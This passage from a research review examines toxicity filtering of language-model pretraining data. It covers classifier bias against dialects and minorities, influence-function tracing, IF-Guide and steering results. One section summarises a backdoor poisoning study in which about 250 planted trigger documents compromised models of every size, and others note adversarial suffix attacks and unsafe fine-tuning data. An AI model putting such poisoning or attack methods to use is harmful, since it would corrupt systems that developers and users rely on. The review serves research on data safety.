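| Perspective, all toxic pages | Experts | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Judge, all toxic pages | Experts | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Judge, hate and violence | Experts | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| HarmFormer, all toxic pages | Judge | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| HarmFormer, hate and violence | Judge | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Perspective missed half of the toxic pages, partly because it was not designed to find fraud guides or medical misinformation. HarmFormer's overall figures look good, but pornography, which is easy to recognise, raises them. On hate and violence, the category closest to toxicity in the usual sense, it missed more than half of the toxic pages, and about four in ten of the pages it flagged were false positives. Most of these were "reporting" pages, which describe a hateful statement or attack without endorsing it. The judge is also unreliable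 on such pages, so HarmFormer learned from unreliable labels for them.

These precision figures may not carry over to a raw web crawl. The test sets contain far more toxic pages than the web does, which tends to raise precision, but also more borderline pages, which tends to lower it. Mendu and colleagues argue that models need topical text to handle sensitive subjects well. They left testing this to future work, which would require training a model on the filtered corpus.

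### Whose text disappears

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the documents that C4's word list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% of the documents fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were the identity terms most likely to be removed. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removed documents mentioning these words were therefore offensive or sexual, but the list also removed legislative debates on same-sex marriage.

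The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels come from a model built on tweets, so they may be imprecise for web pages, but labelling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

Trained classifiers have a similar bias. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces it to two problems with the labelled examples. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. And because many toxic comments target minorities, the names of those groups appear disproportionately in the examples labelled toxic. A model that learns from such labels, directly or through a classifier, will tend to avoid the dialect and the names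 as well as the abuse.

Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One of them, which steers the model's activations, multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minorities. Another, at its strongest setting, made perplexity almost 400 times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English, up from about three times higher in the original model. These results show that biased labels can damage a model, but they don't measure the damage from filtering pretraining data, which none of the four methods does.

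Welbl and colleagues measured this on their filtered C4 models, whose loss rose most on text about and by minority groups. Filtering also created new gaps. The standard model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, while the filtered models did worse on actresses. The standard model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, but filtering increased loss most on text about Hispanic Americans.

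Loss can understate this kind of damage, as Welbl and colleagues show for output screening. If a screen accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A screen that accepts only 1 in 100 texts about actresses but every other text would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token. That increase looks negligible, even though the system would almost stop writing about actresses.

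Filters still make dialect errors, but the errors differ by filter and dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters that check prompts for image generators. One wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but less than 15.6% in Jamaican English. Another missed toxic prompts more often when they were in dialect. A developer would therefore have to test each filter on each dialect.

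*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared seven pretraining filters on five samples of about 100,000 Common Crawl documents each, counting how many mentions of people with Wikidata entries each filter removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A classifier used for the open corpus Dolma removed 0.9% for women and 0.3% for men, and Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, removed about 0.1% for both. Part of the gap between women and men is due to pornography, since the women whose mentions were removed most often were pornographic actors. The developer may want to remove those pages, but doing so also changes which women appear in the training data.

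Two of the seven filters select text for quality and don't screen for harm. The one trained to select Wikipedia-like text removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged. The one trained on OpenWebText removed 45% and kept 69% of the flagged ones. Removing sentences at random at the same rates would have kept 85% and 55% of the flagged sentences, so both filters raised the share of flagged text in the corpus. This fits the finding of Longpre and colleagues that models trained on quality-filtered data were more toxic.

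Quality filters may also cause some of the lost coverage that people attribute to toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, tested whether a small language model's ability to predict each term was related to the scores that its corpus's filters gave to sentences using the term. The model was better at predicting terms with higher quality scores, but toxicity scores had no significant relationship with its performance. This is only a correlation in one corpus, but it suggests that making a toxicity classifier fairer would not be enough to restore the missing text.

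### Where people and classifiers disagree

After Welbl and colleagues filtered strongly, human raters found most of the output with high toxicity scores harmless. The classifier had not changed, but toxic output had become rarer, so false alarms made up more of what it flagged. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 in 1,000 continuations are toxic, it flags 80 correctly and 9 wrongly. If filtering cuts the toxic ones to 10, it flags 8 correctly and about 10 wrongly. The mistakes also have a pattern. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

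The same problem occurs with dialect. When Welbl and colleagues had the strictly filtered model continue tweets, Perspective still scored its output as more toxic after African American English than after White-aligned English, with toxicity probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found no clear difference, though they saw only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect. A developer who kept filtering until the scores were equal might remove the dialect rather than the toxicity.

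*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared four pretraining filters, three guardrails and two human annotators on sentences from Common Crawl. A guardrail is a separate model that checks what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. Within the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, most of the systems flagged sentences mentioning some groups more often than others. C4's word list flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. For the guardrail Llama Guard, the figures were 38% and 22%. Because the set contains only sentences already flagged by a filter, the percentages don't measure how much text about each group a filter would remove from the whole web.

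The annotators, two linguistics students, read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. These percentages can't be read as general error rates, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators considered more than whether a sentence was toxic.

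Filters also missed some harmful text. One guardrail, MD-Judge, put 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters in its category for toxicity and offensive representation. The guardrails' results often differed, partly because their makers define harm differently. Llama Guard, whose categories come from Meta's usage policy, most often flagged possible violations of copyright and privacy, which toxicity filters don't check for.

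The two annotators gave the same answer 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because they wanted to keep most sentences. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46. They disagreed because they found reasons both to remove and to keep similar text. Of the sentences about sex work, they marked 41 for removal because the text treated people as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible. Some of the sentences in the two groups were very similar advertisements.

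### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check which mistakes a developer's filter makes. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training corpora and found eight approaches to harmful content, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, website blacklists and reliance on trusted sources. They found no mention of such filtering in the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, an early Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Disclosure has also become vaguer. Both the filtered and unfiltered versions of C4 are public, but later reports tend to mention "heuristics" and "classifiers" without details. Dolma's creators, however, released their filters and tested the toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

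Two technical reports from 2026 also describe their filtering in too little detail for a reader to estimate how much news, health advice or dialect it removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers data quality in great detail, including the precision (98.2%) and recall (96.5%) of a detector for blank pages in scanned documents, but it gives no thresholds or error rates for the removal of sexually explicit material and personal data. It leaves detectors for particular harms to future work. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions, in its safety section, filtering the training data for "certain personal information and other sensitive data".

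### How far better classifiers would help

Supporters of filtering can reply that these are faults of particular filters, which better engineering could fix. Welbl and colleagues themselves say that less biased classifiers might reduce toxicity without worsening coverage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* provides some evidence for this. The Beam team tested text-quality classifiers on hand-picked pages that were likely to fool them, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a widely used open classifier scored 0.52 and the team's own scored 0.91. Toxicity is a different target, but developers train both kinds of classifier in much the same way.

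Better classifiers should fix errors that almost everyone would recognise, such as labelling a safety data sheet as severe abuse or treating a news report on an attack as an endorsement of it. Labels from people who know African American English should reduce errors on text in that dialect, and splitting long documents into passages should make it easier to detect abuse buried in otherwise harmless text. Language-model judges already avoid many of the mistakes that word lists make, and they will probably become cheap enough to use more widely.

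Other errors depend on what one counts as harm. Welbl and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately about what was toxic, scoring 0.49 on the same scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts who worked for Mendu and colleagues reached 0.77 with detailed guidelines. The tasks were different, but better guidelines probably do make labels more consistent, because they settle disputed cases in advance. Other people might reasonably settle those cases differently. Even with a perfect classifier, a developer would still have to choose a rule for cases such as advertisements for sex work.

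Filtering is also difficult because the same text can be acceptable from one speaker and not from another. Welbl and colleagues accept that members of a minority can safely use a slur they have reclaimed, but think a language model should not, because it has no identity of its own. Knowing how readers react to a document is therefore not enough to decide whether a model should train on it. The decision also depends on what the model would learn from the document, which toxicity classifiers do not measure.

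## Why rare text can matter more than its share of the data

Toxic documents made up only 0.6% of C4, but a model trained on it wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 44% of harmless prompts. The 25 attempts account for much of the difference. Researchers have also proposed several reasons why a little toxic text might have a large effect. A prompt can make toxic continuations far more likely, surprising text changes a model more than predictable text does, a model may have to memorise rare examples, and a fixed number of documents may be enough to teach a behaviour however large the corpus is. The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

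### Prompts that point to toxic sources

Suppose that 1% of the documents in a corpus are toxic, and that a certain phrase is 500 times as likely to appear in a toxic document as in a harmless one. Before we see the phrase, the odds that a document is toxic are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, seeing the phrase multiplies those odds by 500, which makes them 500 to 99, a probability of about 83%. The text that follows the phrase depends on the kind of document, so a model that predicts it well must behave roughly as if it had done this calculation.

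For a phrase like this, filtering helps less than the share of toxic documents removed suggests. If a filter removes 80% of the toxic documents, their share of the corpus falls to 0.2%, but text containing the phrase still has a 50% chance of coming from a toxic document. For a phrase that is equally common in both kinds of document, the same filter cuts that probability from 1% to 0.2%. To lower the probability for the first phrase to 5%, a developer would have to remove 99% of the toxic documents, leaving about 1 in 9,500 documents toxic.

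But real filters don't remove toxic documents at random. If the phrase is openly rude, the filter will probably catch documents containing it before other toxic ones, and the ratio of 500 will fall along with the toxic share. If the phrase is a code word that the classifier doesn't recognise, the ratio may rise.

Most toxic prompts are probably much weaker clues than the phrase in the example. On C4, filtering reduced the estimated rate of toxic continuations about as much for toxic prompts as for harmless ones. Bayes' rule predicts this when the chance of a toxic continuation is low to begin with. If a prompt gives an 8% chance of a toxic continuation, cutting the toxic share of the data to a fifth of its original size lowers that chance to about 1.7%, a nearly proportional drop.

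Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every unmodified model they tested to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked harmless but contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of". At least a tenth of the prompts came from unreliable news sites or from pages that users had shared on banned or restricted Reddit forums. A training-data filter would have to be almost perfect to make much difference for prompts like these.

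### Surprising text pushes harder

During training, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is p − 1, so training pushes that logit up in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.99 for a token predicted at 0.01 and 0.1 for one predicted at 0.9. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the same factor scales a token's effect on all the model's parameters, so text that a model already predicts confidently hardly changes it.

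This would give toxic text extra weight if it were much more surprising than other text, but on average it is only slightly more surprising. The losses of Welbl and colleagues' standard model correspond to typical probabilities of about 7% per token in toxic documents and 10% in the mildest ones, which give pushes of roughly 0.93 and 0.90. But a few words can matter much more than the average. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, report that the tokens carrying the unsafe content of a response have disproportionately strong gradients, while the harmless words around them dilute the signal.

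Even a very strong push does not give rare text more than its share of the final result. In the earlier example, an insult follows an opening 3% of the time. Once a model has learned this rate, the insult's logit gets an upward push of 0.97 each time the insult follows, and a downward push of 0.03, the insult's own probability, each time it doesn't. Over 100 occurrences, the 3 upward pushes and the 97 downward pushes each total 2.91, so they cancel and the model stays at 3%. The size of the gradient helps to explain why a model can learn something new from few examples, but not why rare text would outweigh common text in the end, unless nothing in the rest of the corpus pushes the other way.

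### Memorising the long tail

Some examples are so unusual that a model can only get them right by remembering them. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) studies this in classification, where a model assigns a label to each input. It counts an example's label as memorised if a model trained with the example predicts the label but probably would not if trained without that example.

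Feldman argues that an accurate model may have to memorise training examples because many datasets have a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a program identifies birds, and a tenth of the photographs it will be given show species for which it has only one training example each. If it treats single examples as noise, it will get most of that tenth wrong. There is no way for it to distinguish the flukes in advance, so the most accurate policy may be to memorise every single example. The survey *SoK* (2023) adds that a model probably memorises everything in the tail, including useless and mislabelled examples, but only some of these affect its predictions on other examples.

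Memorised examples can also affect outputs that don't repeat them exactly. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of what it has seen. If the same holds for abusive text, a model could put a slur it has seen only a few times into a sentence pattern it learned from harmless text.

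The theory is of limited help in explaining toxic output. It is about predicting labels rather than generating text, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, notes that it is unclear how well such results carry over to typical datasets. Most toxic text also isn't in the tail in Feldman's sense. C4 contains about 2 million toxic documents, and common insults recur often, so a model can learn them without memorising any particular page. The theory fits a slur that only one small community uses, but it fits a recipe in a rare dialect equally well, so it gives no reason to think that toxic text is special.

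### When the number of documents matters more than the share

Filters reduce the share of harmful text in a corpus, but for deliberately planted text, the number of documents may matter more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, studied backdoors, behaviours a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

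A likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text. Adding more clean text therefore does little to counter the planted behaviour, and almost every document that contains the trigger is a planted one, however few there are. Ordinary toxic text is different because insults usually follow openings that also have many polite continuations, and adding more of those makes the insults less likely. The experiment shows that a tiny share of the data can be enough to teach a behaviour, but it doesn't imply that 250 rude web pages would make a 13-billion-parameter model rude. Some natural text may resemble the planted text, such as a phrase that occurs almost exclusively in one hostile forum.

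The share matters again when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants. A small amount of bad text does disproportionate damage if a is below 1, and less damage than its share would suggest if a is above 1.

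Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the training objective depends smoothly on ε and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum of the loss. A small step away from such a minimum raises the loss very little. But the exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time.

To explain this, they solved a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. A parameter q describes how quickly such examples thin out. The exponent relating damage to the corrupted share is q/(q + 2) if the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful. With q = 4, these are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the corrupted share to a tenth of its original size would reduce the damage to about a fifth in the first case and a thirtieth in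 the second. The smooth theory predicts a hundredth. The same bad text could therefore do more or less damage than its share, depending on how much good data there is. The theory covers prediction quality, not rudeness, and the experiments used larger shares of bad text than backdoor studies do.

Small amounts of harmful text can also matter in fine-tuning, where the model sees far less text than in pretraining. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for tracing behaviour back to training data, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless conversations, then repeated the fine-tuning with 66 to 97 unsafe conversations added, less than 1% of the total. The share of answers that a judge model gave the worst safety score rose for all three models on all three sets of harmful requests, by 4 to 24 percentage points. The largest rise was from 62% to 86%, for Llama 3.1-8B.

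The figure of 62% without any unsafe examples shows that much of the behaviour had other causes. The training also went through the examples five times, so each one probably influenced the model much more than a single page does in pretraining. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity.

### Is toxic text harder to unlearn?

Gehman and colleagues suggested two reasons why toxicity remained in GPT-2 after further training. The model may have memorised toxic text, or toxic examples may be more salient and therefore harder to unlearn. They did not test either explanation.

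For the point about salience, they cited a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, which brought a method for estimating the effect of individual training examples into deep learning. The paper did not study toxic language or unlearning, so it provides a way to investigate the conjecture rather than evidence for it.

There is also a simpler explanation for their result. GPT-2 originally trained on about 8 million documents, and the further training used only about 150,000, so some of the original behaviour might well survive even if toxic text were no more salient than any other. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to check whether toxic text influences the model more, or takes longer to unlearn, than harmless text that is equally rare and equally surprising. Neither *IF-GUIDE* (2025), the most detailed attempt to trace toxic output with this method, nor *DATE-LM* makes that comparison.

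### How influence functions work

The method that Koh and Liang adapted goes back to work in statistics in the 1970s. An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L(x; θ) for the loss on a document x, and f(θ) for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an insult after a given prompt. The influence of x on f is

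−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x; θ)

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(x; θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It shows which changes to the parameters would make the model predict the document worse, and training moves the parameters the other way.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where the rest of the corpus holds the parameters firmly in place.
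- ∇f(θ) converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in the output.

Suppose the model has only one parameter, the slope of the loss on the document is −2, the curvature is 4, and the slope of f is 3. The influence is −3 × 1/4 × (−2) = 1.5. It is positive, so giving the document more weight makes the insult more likely. Removing the document from a training set of N would change f by about −1.5/N.

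If the curvature were 0.4 instead of 4, the influence would be 15. This is another way rare text can matter more than its share of the data, because a document about something the rest of the corpus seldom covers may move the parameters in a direction that little other text constrains. The formula treats toxic and harmless documents the same way, so whether toxic text has unusual influence has to be measured.

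The full Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it. One common method, EK-FAC, treats the model's layers as independent of one another.

### Finding the text behind toxic output

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to look for the training text that makes a model toxic. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. They selected prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with original continuations that Detoxify, an open-source classifier, rated as toxic, and calculated each training document's average influence on the probability of those continuations. They then removed the most influential documents and retrained the model from scratch.

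Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by only 10% at most. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 13%. On the same model, filtering with a simple word list cut toxicity probability by 30% with a much smaller loss of accuracy. If a small group of documents caused most of the toxicity, and the scores could identify them, removing a tenth of the corpus should have lowered toxicity much more.

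Coalson and colleagues mainly blame the scores. Influential documents often contained many common tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks, which are unrelated to toxicity. Scoring a document of thousands of tokens as a whole can also miss a short abusive passage, and it counts the surrounding text as equally harmful.

The improved method, IF-Guide, subtracts a document's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones, so that common words no longer score highly. It also scores each token separately and treats the top 1% as candidates. It ranks documents with many high-scoring candidates first, then works down the list, selecting the candidates and their nearest neighbours until it has 2% of all the tokens in the corpus.

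IF-Guide keeps these tokens as context for what follows, but trains the model not to produce them. Ordinary training minimises −log p for every token. IF-Guide does the same for most tokens, but minimises +log p for the selected ones, which lowers their probability.

Coalson and colleagues compared IF-Guide with two filters and two other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a trained model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) leaves the model as it is and uses a second model to steer each choice of token away from toxic text. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters:

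| Method | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity filter | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.02 | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 22.2 | 46.4% |
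| IF-Guide and RAD | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.003 | not reported | 47.4% |

Coalson and colleagues replaced the text that the toxicity filter removed with clean text, so the amount of data stayed the same, and toxicity probability still fell by two-fifths. Compared with the older filtering studies, this is better evidence that the drop comes from removing toxic text rather than from having less text.

IF-Guide reduced toxic continuations much more than the filter did. If all prompts of one kind were alike, the filter would leave 39% of the original rate of toxic continuations on toxic prompts, and IF-Guide would leave 6%. But IF-Guide trains the model against the text it selects, so this is not a comparison of two ways of removing data. The failed retraining experiment removed whole documents, so it doesn't show how much of IF-Guide's success comes from finding the right tokens and how much comes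 from penalising them.

IF-Guide also made the model less fluent. Fluency fell more in a Llama model of similar size, whose perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Coalson and colleagues suspect that a billion tokens were too few for the larger models and expect the loss to shrink with more data, but they could not test this. The penalty itself may also reduce fluency, because log p has no lower limit and training can keep reducing it long after a token has become unlikely enough.

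Some of IF-Guide's advantage over the toxicity filter may depend on the classifier, because Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the toxic examples and to score the results. When they scored Pythia-1B's output with a different classifier, designed to detect veiled toxicity such as stereotypes, IF-Guide reduced toxicity probability from 0.56 to 0.23, while the toxicity filter reduced it to 0.41. IF-Guide still did clearly better, but by a smaller margin.

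### What changed inside the model

Coalson and colleagues used 426 prompts for which the ordinary Pythia-1B predicted a toxic next token to see where in the model toxic words arise. They converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, which the model normally does only at its last layer. In the ordinary model, the probability of toxic tokens began to rise around layer 10 and then rose sharply. The DPO model showed the same pattern until the last three layers, where the average probability fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. In the IF-Guide model, the average probability never exceeded 0.004 at any layer.

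One of Coalson and colleagues' experiments suggests that the IF-Guide model still learns something about toxicity, contrary to their conclusion that it avoids toxic concepts entirely. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts, then added multiples of this difference to the last layer as the model generated text. This increased toxicity in the ordinary model but had no effect in the IF-Guide model, where subtracting the difference instead raised toxicity probability to 1. A model with no trace of toxic language should not become completely toxic after one simple change to its activations. The result fits better with a model that has learned to recognise toxic contexts and steer away from them, and Coalson and colleagues interpret the difference as a direction that suppresses toxicity.

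The IF-Guide model was nonetheless harder to attack. In a test with a 410-million-parameter version, an automated search looked for strings that provoke toxic answers when added to a prompt. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time against the IF-Guide model and about 40% against the ordinary and DPO models.

IF-Guide also worked on models that were already trained. With up to 800 million tokens of further training, toxicity probability fell to between a quarter and an eighth of its original level, and fluency hardly changed. This suggests that later training can counter much of the effect of toxic pretraining text, at least in ordinary output.

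Scoring very large corpora takes a lot of computing time. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The smallest Pythia model took 7.5 hours and worked nearly as well. At that rate, 1.15 trillion tokens would take about 8,600 hours, roughly 15 times as long as the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* project needed to run a small safety classifier over the same amount. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that nobody has shown whether IF-Guide would beat a lightweight classifier of individual tokens given the same amount of compute. The tests on other models also reused the same tokens from the same corpus, so it is unclear whether the method's findings would carry over to new text.

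### Do influence scores predict the effect of removal?

Influence functions estimate only the effect of a very small change in a document's weight. As Matlin and colleagues note, removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture of training data are different interventions, and an estimate for one may not hold for another. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large neural networks.

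*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence functions find the training text that a model's correct answers depend on. The researchers trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any text that had a certain property, such as sentences with a particular grammatical construction. Comparing the two models showed which test cases a model could get right only because of the removed text. On average, the examples that influence functions scored highly for those cases were relevant, but many did not have the property. A page that scores highly for toxic output may therefore not be toxic, and removing it could do more harm than good.

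Redundancy is another problem. If a thousand pages teach the same insult, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might change a lot. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes experiments with 270 small models trained with different groups of sentences removed. It warns that influence functions may miss such group effects and that their scores may not predict how large the effect of a removal will be.

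Yu and colleagues measured the effect of redundancy by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that one well-known method recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. This was partly because each token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once a model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for the tokens that state it, so they add almost nothing to the gradient. Removing that factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the recovery rate in one test from 1% to 100%. This supports Coalson and colleagues' decision to score tokens instead of documents.

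In *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues found that the best conventional safety classifier identified planted unsafe conversations better than methods that trace influence. The gap widened when they added examples of a model refusing harmful requests, because the influence methods often flagged these refusals as unsafe. But when they removed the 30 most suspicious conversations and retrained, the model was safer in all nine comparisons when an influence method had chosen them than when the classifier had. The examples that look most harmful may not be the ones that change a model most. However, removing 30 examples sometimes made a model less safe, so chance probably plays a large part in these differences.

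Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the strongest reason for doubt. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the examples in a fine-tuning dataset, to try to change how often four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers changed the models in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

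Harmful requests showed a similar pattern. On one safety test, where higher is safer, the original model scored 0.79. Deleting the examples that supposedly weakened refusal left the score at 0.78. Rewriting the answers in the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal raised it to 0.88, although the model also refused more harmless requests. IF-Guide also achieved little by deleting influential documents but a lot by training against selected tokens. A high influence score may therefore show where changing the training text would have the most effect, even when deleting that text has almost none.

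## Whether some toxic text should stay in the training data

Removing toxic text can also remove things a model needs. Heavy filtering made models worse at general prediction and, in tests by Longpre and colleagues, worse at recognising toxicity. Some researchers suggest that removing toxic text can even make the finished assistant more toxic. They argue that post-training can only adjust what pretraining has put into a model, so a model that represents toxicity poorly will be harder to steer away from it. One objection is that a model that has learned less abuse also has less to suppress.

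### Why a rare concept might be hard to control

The main evidence for keeping toxic text comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard. Their argument starts with a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers, and shifting the activations against the direction for toxicity makes toxic output less likely.

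A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for medical vocabulary are vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.8. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. If the dot product were 0.2, the side effect would be a quarter of the size. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

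Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

The entanglement measure uses an absolute value because opposite directions also interfere with each other. When N concepts share M dimensions, the most entangled concept has an entanglement of at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

The researchers tested whether rare concepts are more entangled on tiny models with four dimensions. The training data came from three artificial sources, each of which produced four distinct sequences, so the models had 12 features to represent. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43, but the measured level was about 0.8. When one source supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled than this, and adding data from that source lowered their entanglement towards 0.8.

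By analogy, a model trained on C4 might represent toxicity in a direction it also uses for unrelated things. But the analogy is loose, because a real model has far more dimensions and the full C4 contains about 2 million toxic documents, which may be enough to give toxicity a fairly distinct direction.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues then trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, while the amount of C4 stayed the same. They trained two models on each mixture. They used Perspective to score the models' output from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

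They tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering shifted the activations of 30 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text, at three strengths. Prompting simply told the model to be respectful. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text:

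| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
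| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. After every treatment, the model trained on it was less toxic than the C4 model. Supervised fine-tuning did little more than cancel the 4chan model's initial disadvantage, while DPO reduced its toxicity much more, with almost no extra loss. Steered models were least toxic with 10% 4chan text. Those with more were somewhat more toxic, but still less toxic than the C4 model.

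Toxicity also became slightly easier to read from the models' internal activations, as Li and colleagues predicted. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless statements using the activations of a single attention head. With 25% 4chan text, the probes' average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher than with none. The number of heads with highly accurate probes grew more noticeably, which matters because steering works best on those heads. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in the larger models.

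### How far the 4chan result goes

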